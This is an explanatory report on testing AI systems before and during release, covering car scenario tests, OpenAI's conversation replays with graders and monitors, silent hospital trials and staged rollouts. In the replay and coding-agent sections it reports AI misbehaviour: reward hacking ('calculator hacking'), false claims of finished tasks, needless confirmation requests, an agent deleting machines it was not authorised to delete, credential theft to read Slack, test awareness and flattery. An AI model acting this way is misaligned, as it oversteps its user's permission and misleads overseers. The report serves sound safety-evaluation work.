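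To estimate the remaining risk using scenario tests, testers need to know how common each kind of scenario is, just as the fruit model's failure rate depended on the share of bagged fruit. Suppose a car's software handles two kinds of case. In 95 per cent of cases it follows another car, and it fails in 0.01 per cent of these. In the other 5 per cent a pedestrian steps out, and it fails in 2 per cent of these. The overall failure rate is 0.11 per cent, but a test suite with equal numbers of both cases would give a rate of 1 per cent, about nine times too high. The shares are hard to measure and change with new roads and roadworks.

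The usual alternative is to sample scenarios as they occur in normal driving, which is what a car does when it simply accumulates miles. Developers tend to think that chosen scenarios find more faults. Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on where the fault is. Take a budget of 10,000 runs, 100 kinds of scenario, and one fault that causes a failure in 1 per cent of the scenarios of a single kind:

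| Share of driving made up by the faulty kind | Failures on the road | Chance of finding the fault with 10,000 random runs | Chance with 100 runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million scenarios | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 scenarios | Over 99.99% | 63% |

Chosen scenarios are far better at finding rare faults, but they have a 37 per cent chance of missing one that would cause a failure every 500 scenarios. The number of faults fixed is therefore a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

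Road tests do have a stopping rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the one in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any part breaking down. If the acceptable rate is one hazardous event per million kilometres, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without one to pass at the 5 per cent significance level. The rule assumes that the routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazards, so testers still need to think about scenarios.

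The number of scenarios a car has passed, even 100,000, doesn't measure how safe it is, though developers have good reasons to test with chosen scenarios. Scenario testing is meant to find faults, which developers can fix without knowing a failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues largely agree about that purpose. Developers can also argue that demonstrating safety by distance alone would take millions or billions of miles, that exact shares for every kind of scenario are unobtainable, and that monitoring after release will correct their estimates. Even so, a rough estimate of the shares, with its uncertainty stated, would be more useful to a regulator than none.

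### What the UN rules accept

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted common rules for automated driving. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria". One version of the rules, UN Regulation 185, suits countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, can also apply in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

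Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. Each country decides whether to adopt the global version, as the US road-safety agency NHTSA explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't write the global version into law. China told the UN working party in January that its own regulation would follow the draft and add more detailed provisions.

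Under these rules a manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Simulation counts as evidence alongside track and road tests. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that the draft requires manufacturers to record the assumptions and limits of their simulators, estimate numerical errors and explain any differences from real results. Simulation quality should be proportionate to the risk, but the draft sets no minimum fidelity. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, and the title is premature because the rules are not yet law, but the account is consistent with the official documents. A proposal from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

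Authorities can check the evidence by running their own tests. A European Commission proposal from April, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would also let them test in simulation, provided the simulator can handle the scenarios. Another text on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors change the starting conditions or parameter ranges, up to and beyond the edge of the operating conditions, which would make it harder to pass by preparing for a known list of tests. But if assessors use the manufacturer's simulator, any fault in it will also affect their results, so they still need some tests on a track or road.

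The rules do not specify how many scenarios are enough or how often a vehicle may fail. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers therefore have to propose their own stopping rule and acceptable level of risk, and persuade the authority that both are reasonable.

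Guidance on the evidence was still under discussion in November, and the Commission had listed the provisions on testing and credibility for further work. Japan has also asked for a review of end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from interpreting sensor data to deciding how to drive. With older designs, testers can skip the cameras and give the planning software a list of simulated objects. They can't do this with an end-to-end model, so the simulator must produce sensor data realistic enough for the system to respond as it would on the road.

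## Running a new model on real inputs without using its answers

When a new model replaces an old one, its developers can often test it on real inputs instead of simulated ones, because they already have records of what people asked the old model. In a replay test, they feed those recorded inputs to the new model. In a silent trial, they run the new model on live inputs while the old system or a person still makes the decisions. Nobody acts on the new model's answers in either test, so a bad answer does no harm.

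### How OpenAI replays conversations

OpenAI calls its replay test deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. They cut each conversation just after the chosen message and discard the rest.
3. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
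4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
5. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grader for each. A grader is a fixed prompt that has another model judge whether a reply shows that misbehaviour.
6. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
7. After release, the same graders mark real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

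Suppose a user asks for a total in the fourth message of a chat about a tax return. The candidate model receives the first three exchanges, with the old model's replies unchanged, and answers the fourth message.

Freezing the graders stops the researchers from adjusting them after seeing the real results, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. If a grader misses half of all invented facts, it does so both before and after release, so the forecast can match the rate measured later even though both are half the true rate.

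The study used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. OpenAI left out large business accounts, requests from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover forbidden content, such as hate or replies that reinforce a user's delusions, and the other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

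### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One uses OpenAI's usual difficult-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the 20 categories. The other forecasts that each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The results therefore could not have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI had already decided to release the model by then. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

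Replay did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the categories that both methods cover, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. None of the four models failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. That is a weakness of the test, but this one category accounts for much of the gap between the methods. Without it, replay is right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

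Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Last model's rate | Replay forecast | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
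| Stating facts that the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as its predecessor. The same-rate forecast cannot predict such an increase because it always assumes no change. But replay also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, and they became more common.

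Overall, replay did not beat the same-rate forecast. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a statistical test gave no support for an advantage (p = 0.66). The researchers scored a forecast p against a realised rate q with the penalty

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. When rates are this low, the cost of being wrong by a given factor is proportional to q, so common misbehaviours count most. Replay lost more on invented facts and calculator hacking than it gained in all 11 categories where it did better. Leaving out invented facts alone would reverse the result, so a handful of categories decide it either way.

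A copying error in the April analysis put the last model's rate of invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the average favour replay, though not convincingly (p = 0.20). Williams and colleagues found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes. Replay still beat the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they do not call this confirmed, because they had also corrected that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

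OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), emphasizes the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the corrected figures for GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than the same-rate forecast in 8 of 11 such categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a release decision. However, the same-rate forecast must be wrong in any category selected for having changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

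OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. A developer can therefore use replay to spot a misbehaviour that may be about to triple in frequency, but should check any alarming or reassuring figure by another method before relying on it.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing what the developers wanted. When Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, their audit detected the behaviour, so it would have done so before release. The audit therefore caught the only significant new kind of misalignment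 they know of in ChatGPT during the period, though it was a fairly common one.

Replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, well below the previous model's 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the previous model's rate.

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Because the inputs match, any difference between this second replay and real use comes from the environment. Any difference between the two replays comes from the shift in inputs. As a formula,

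forecast / realised = (forecast / second replay) × (second replay / realised).

Suppose the forecast is 12, the second replay gives 10 and the realised rate is 20. The older inputs multiplied the forecast by 1.2 and the environment multiplied it by 0.5, so the forecast is 0.6 times the realised rate. The two errors partly cancel, as some did in the study.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was the software that generated the replayed answers, which differed from the software that serves real users, and they have since addressed this. Shifted inputs mattered less, but that may not hold for every release. These four models were similar and came out within about seven months. A model with new abilities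 could attract quite different requests.

Inputs also shift while a model is in use. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

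OpenAI later found a way to cancel some of the environment error. For the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, its report on the model's safety, OpenAI replayed the same kind of traffic with both the new model and GPT-5.5 and compared the results. If the environment halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison doesn't cancel errors that affect only the new model, which can occur, for example, if that model relies more on a tool that the environment simulates badly.

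This comparison predicted about as much forbidden content overall as before, with sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. The replay produced no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10 per cent level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one unchanged category in ten could appear to have changed. A developer that keeps improving its test may also never learn how accurate the test is. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software in the meantime, so GPT-5.4 was the only release with a blind check.

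### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat mostly requires text. A coding agent also edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. A candidate model that did all this on live systems during a test could cause the kind of damage the test is meant to predict.

Such damage has happened in real use. An OpenAI employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files.

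For replays of coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had a second language model stand in for the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real system would have given. It has four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the same result as before, including any network failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed-off environment where the simulator can run commands
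- a database of commands and responses from other conversations
- access to network services that allows reading but not changing anything

To measure the simulator's fidelity, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a task and a simulated one and asked which was real. If GPT-5.4 could not tell them apart, it should choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases at first, and in 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all four aids. The tests drew on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff.

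That result probably makes the simulator look better than it is, because GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, and the researchers had tuned the prompts for both over eight rounds. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and newer models doing the tasks, the simulated version won about 42 per cent of the time. Even a convincing simulation could change how often the candidate misbehaves. The original conversation also becomes less useful once the new model does something different from the old one.

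A more direct check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in replay with those in real use. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier tasks, the rates were close to the original ones. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff.

Serious misbehaviour is rare enough that even large replays produce few cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put its rate at 0.01 per cent for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 staff coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a broader list of misbehaviours. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 53 per cent fewer for Astra, for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. If the runs are independent,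 the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 30 to 69 per cent fewer, so the improvement is real in this test but its size is uncertain. Signs of test awareness also appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, which may have affected Astra's behaviour.

Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, a change for the worse that the total doesn't show. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because customers set different tasks.

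### Replays with public data

Because outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's records, Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Three newer models each answered the last message in 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They were still useful, correctly predicting which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference.

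An outside group could thus get a rough idea of which misbehaviours are common, but would struggle to distinguish two similar models. WildChat also consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', and it is of little use for coding agents.

### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI's replays of chats stop after one reply, so they may miss problems that build up over a conversation. For example, a new model that flatters people slightly more than the old one might convince a user over 30 messages that a hopeless business plan is brilliant, with the worst reply coming at the end. In a replay, the old model wrote the first 29 replies and may have talked the user out of the plan by then. OpenAI's researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but that result may be weak evidence about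 slow effects of this kind.

Replay is also limited by the size of the sample. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, 200,000 replays will produce about 20 cases, and the estimated rate could by chance be anywhere from about 6 to 15 per 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

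### Silent trials in hospitals

A replay uses archived data, which may differ from the data as they first arrived. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 8:00 and the result reaches the patient's record at 9:10, but the archive files it under 8:00. In a replay, a model that warns of sepsis would have the result 70 minutes before any real system could. A silent trial exposes this mistake because the model can use only what is in the record at the time.

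To test a model this way, a hospital connects a finished version to its live records and stores the scores where no clinician can see them. Reviewers who haven't seen the scores later establish which patients were ill, and the hospital compares their findings with the scores. It can also count the alerts that staff would have received on each ward and shift, to see whether they could have coped.

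Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model with the scores hidden in this way. Such a trial needs many patients. If 2.9 per cent of visits involve sepsis, a large hospital group with 200,000 visits a year would have about 5,800 cases, enough to examine subgroups of patients separately.

Most hospitals are smaller and have to wait longer for evidence. If a model catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the standard error of that figure is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 cases. Collecting 200 cases takes about 6,900 visits, or ten weeks at a hospital with 100 visits a day. If children make up a twentieth of the visits and get sepsis at the same rate, it would take almost four years to reach the same precision for them.

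While the scores are hidden, the model may be right about a patient whom the staff have overlooked, and nobody will know until the review. A hospital could let an independent monitor alert the staff in an emergency, but that patient's outcome would then no longer show what happens without the model. The hospital should decide whether to allow such alerts before the trial starts.

### Silent trials in driving

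Carmakers call a silent trial "shadow mode." A person or an approved system drives while the new software receives the same sensor data and calculates what it would do. The car records the software's decisions without carrying them out, and engineers look at where those decisions differ from what the driver did.

Someone has to judge which side was right in a disagreement, and that requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad recommend storing the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for each decision. They cite a large American field trial of collision warnings that recorded video, along with vehicle data ten times a second. Analysts could then sort the results into correct alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert.

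Records that omit the type of failure can mislead. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been misses, which are usually far more dangerous. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can be too optimistic about the software.

Software running silently alongside a driver can agree with the driver and still be wrong. If both miss a cyclist who happens to stop in time, the log shows no disagreement and no accident, so a test that only compares the software with the driver would count this as a success.

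### When the right answer never appears

After a silent trial, evaluators often can't tell whether an answer was correct, because somebody acted before the outcome occurred. For a driving decision, Salako and Muhammad accept the observed outcome as direct evidence only if neither the decision nor any later intervention changed it. In a silent trial, the driver's actions still change the outcome, even though the software's decisions don't.

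A calculation can sometimes estimate what would have happened if the software had been in control. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 14 m/s and the driver brakes 40 metres away, whereas the software would have braked at 25 metres. On a dry road, braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 14² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16.3 metres to stop, so the software would have stopped in time. On a wet road, at 4 m/s², the car needs 24.5 metres and would have stopped half a metre short of the queue.

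This works because a stationary queue doesn't react. If the software would have pulled out to pass a cyclist, the evaluators again need simulated road users, which rely on assumptions about behaviour.

In hospitals, treatment can distort the main results by preventing outcomes the model correctly predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone treats them. A silent model flags 80 of these and 120 of the other 900. Doctors, who can't see the flags, notice 60 of the 100 and prevent the deterioration. The model had flagged 50 of those 60.

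| | True figure | Figure in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate, or did | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 (80%) | 30 (75%) |
| Share of all 200 flags that were correct | 40% | 15% |

The model looks much worse than it is because each of the 50 flagged patients whom the doctors saved counts as a false alarm. The hospital cannot reliably tell those 50 patients from the 120 who were never in danger from its records. However, 30 is the more useful number for estimating how many more patients the model could help, since the doctors had already treated the other 50. It would be too low only if an earlier warning would have helped some of those 50.

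Doctors' decisions about whom to test can bias the results of a silent trial. If the model flags a patient for sepsis but no doctor suspects it, nobody orders a blood culture, and the patient may recover without a diagnosis. A correct warning is then recorded as a mistake. A model that reproduces the doctors' suspicions would therefore score better than one that detects cases they miss. A hospital can reduce this bias by testing a random sample of patients regardless of anyone's suspicion, but some would undergo procedures they may not need.

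While the model's scores are hidden from staff, the hospital cannot learn how they would respond to its warnings, even with perfect records of who was ill. In the example, 30 patients deteriorated after the model had flagged them. For an alert to save them, a nurse would have had to read it, believe it despite earlier false alarms, and find a doctor in time.

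## Small pilots and staged release

In a pilot, people act on the model's answers, which can save a patient or, if wrong, do harm. Organisers keep the pilot small to limit the harm. A pilot also tests the routines around the model, since a clinic may have to change the order of its work to suit the software.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google built a model to detect diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In laboratory tests it did about as well as specialists. It also gave an answer within minutes, whereas Thai clinics could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

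In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. In its first six months, the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to judge. Most clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and less light reached the camera. Google had set a high standard for image quality to prevent wrong answers. But when the system rejected a photograph, the patient needed another attempt or a trip to a distant hospital, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong with the eye.

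When a model rejects some photographs, an accuracy test that leaves them out makes the model look more useful than it is. If a model accepted 79 per cent of photographs and were right about 95 per cent of those, it would give a correct answer for only about 75 per cent of all photographs.

The clinics also had to send every photograph over the internet. Slow connections created queues, and one clinic that lost its connection for two hours screened about 100 patients instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because an immediate referral could mean a long journey.

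Later results suggest the model itself was sound. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for the specialists, and both raised similarly few false alarms. But the study had no comparison group screened in the old way, so it could not establish whether the system saved anyone's sight.

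### The parts of a pilot

A pilot at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had a comparison group. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It displays a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the assistant.

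| Part | What the organisers have to settle | Penda's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Who uses the model, where and for how long | 57 clinicians at 15 clinics, for 11 weeks |
| Comparison group | How to find out what happens without the model | 49 clinicians at the same clinics, whose alerts stayed hidden |
| Outcome measures | What counts as better or worse | Errors that doctors found in the notes, and how patients felt eight days later |
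| Monitoring | Who watches for trouble | Staff tracked ignored alerts and reviewed every reported harm |
| Stopping rule | Which result ends the pilot | Case-by-case review of harms |
| Way back | How to return to the old routine | Clinicians made every decision and could overrule the assistant |

Penda assigned clinicians at random within each clinic, because its clinics serve different kinds of people. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better clinicians all end up in one group, but it does not stop colleagues from learning from each other. One clinician reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI", which would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it was.

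A poorly chosen outcome measure can also mislead. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if Penda had given them an inappropriate medicine (8 per cent) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12 per cent). A pilot that counted only whether patients went elsewhere would therefore make inappropriate prescribing look better than appropriate prescribing.

Agreeing in advance how many serious mistakes will end a pilot avoids the arguments about when to stop that can arise with case-by-case review. Suppose a clinic expects a serious mistake in 2 per cent of cases and agrees to stop if it finds nine among the first 200. It has about a 2 per cent chance of stopping needlessly if the true rate is 2 per cent, and about an 85 per cent chance of stopping if the true rate is 6 per cent.

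Stopping a release also requires a working alternative. A company testing driverless cars on freeways can send them back to city streets, but a clinic that has let its specialists go cannot easily return to its old routine.

### What happened in Nairobi

Penda tested AI Consult thoroughly before launch and fixed several faults, including one that caused a chain of inappropriate pop-ups. Another fault appeared only in live use. Answers slowed as more clinicians used the assistant at once, and could arrive too late to be useful. Penda discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and rewrote the software so that answers took under three seconds on average.

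Clinicians also ignored many alerts. Penda could measure this because the assistant ran silently for the comparison group. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so showing the warnings made little difference. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers, and told each clinician how they ranked. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40 per cent in the comparison group.

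To measure errors, 108 doctors judged the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. After the first month, clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent, which could be due to chance. Between the two periods, clinicians got coaching, faster software and more practice, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

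The assistant prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 13 per cent reduction, this implies that clinicians with the assistant made a treatment error, by the doctors' standard, in about 49 per cent of visits, compared with about 57 per cent without it.

The doctors judged the visits only from the notes, and the assistant encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two doctors who judged the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

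Visits also took longer with the assistant, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the assistant group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call.

Penda found no case in which the assistant's advice caused harm. But early in the pilot, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the assistant issued several red warnings. Warnings did not appear reliably at that stage, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

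### The later randomised trial

A stricter test began four days after the first pilot ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial.

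The results appeared on 26 June 2026 under headlines such as NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Notes improved in the trial, but patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent).

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment could change the direction of the estimate because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the assistant group but only 9 per cent of those in the other group.

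Several factors may explain why fewer errors did not lead to clearly better health. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. This trial offered no incentives to use the assistant. Experts considered 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only about 20 per cent in full and ignored 23 per cent. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used the assistant during the first pilot and learned from it, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

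A large but rare benefit would hardly change a trial's average. For example, Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the assistant with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

### How many cases a pilot needs

Pilots usually compare two failure rates. By convention, organisers accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. The second figure is the pilot's power. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases in each group is

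n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. To tell an error rate of 4 per cent from one of 3 per cent, a pilot needs

16 × 0.035 × 0.965 / 0.01² ≈ 5,400 cases per group.

To tell 0.04 per cent from 0.03 per cent, it needs

16 × 0.00035 × 0.99965 / 0.0001² ≈ 560,000 cases per group.

Errors fall by a quarter in both examples, but detecting the drop takes about 100 times as many cases for the rarer error. Detection depends roughly on the number of errors, and in both pilots there would be about 220 in one group and 165 in the other. At Penda, which has about 1,000 visits a day, the first pilot would take 11 days and the second about three years.

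Agweyu and colleagues wanted to be able to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 per cent, which takes about 2,400 patients per group if their results are independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the researchers multiplied that number by 1.5, which raised it to about 3,500. Allowing for the loss of a tenth of the patients raised it to 3,900 per group, or roughly 7,900 in total. They aimed for 9,000.

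Halving the failure rate was an ambitious target. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the same method, detecting a fall of that size, from 2 to 1.5 per cent, would take about 37,000 patients. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

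### Canary releases and A/B tests

Online services can run much larger pilots, often within days. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of requests to the new version and watch for crashes, slow answers and other faults. If all goes well, they raise the share in steps, perhaps from 1 per cent to 5, 25 and then 100. If not, they send all requests back to the old version. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

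Canary releases are good at catching large faults quickly. Suppose engineers compare 100,000 requests a day to the new version with 100,000 to the old one. If the failure rate rises from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent, they will see about 80 failures instead of 40 on the first day, which would rarely happen by chance. If it rises from 0.03 to 0.04 per cent, they will see about 40 instead of 30, which could easily be chance. By the formula above, they would need almost six days to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this smaller increase.

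Engineers use an A/B test to find out whether a new version is better, rather than whether it is broken. They assign users at random to version A or version B and compare the two groups on an outcome they chose beforehand, such as how many people return the next day. Each user should keep the same version throughout, because some effects, such as growing trust in a chatbot, build up over several visits.

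Analysts can easily check the results of an A/B test too often. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a difference reaches the 5 per cent significance level, they will report a difference between two identical versions about 14 per cent of the time. They can avoid this by waiting until a date fixed in advance to check the results, or by using a stricter threshold at each look.

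A/B tests also miss any outcome that the company doesn't measure. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, although the update had done well in A/B tests.

### How fast to widen a release

After a stage without accidents, a developer has to decide how much larger the next stage can be. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a mathematical method for making this decision for self-driving cars. The method, "confidence bootstrapping", estimates the chance of an accident over a limited amount of further driving, rather than requiring proof that the cars will be safe forever. It allows only as much driving as keeps that chance acceptable, an amount called the "confidence horizon".

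A simple example shows how the reasoning works. Let a be an assessor's confidence, before any driving, that a car has no fault that could cause an accident. If the car does have such a fault, let x be the chance that it would have completed all its driving so far without an accident. For a next stage R times as long as the driving so far, the chance of an accident is

(1 − a)(x − x^(1+R)) / (a + (1 − a)x).

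The top line is the chance that the car has a fault, got through the past without an accident and has one in the next stage. The bottom line is the chance of having had no accident so far, with or without a fault. Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses whichever value gives the worst result. With 90 per cent initial confidence, the limits are:

| Length of the next stage, compared with all driving so far | Highest chance of an accident in that stage |
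|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 0.4% |
| Equally long | 2.6% |
| Three times as long | 4.9% |
| Nine times as long | 7.1% |

Before any driving, the assessor could say only that the chance of an accident was at most 10 per cent. After 1,000 trips without an accident, the worst case for the next 1,000 is a car that has an accident about once in 1,400 trips. A much more dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and a much safer one would probably complete the next 1,000 trips without an accident too.

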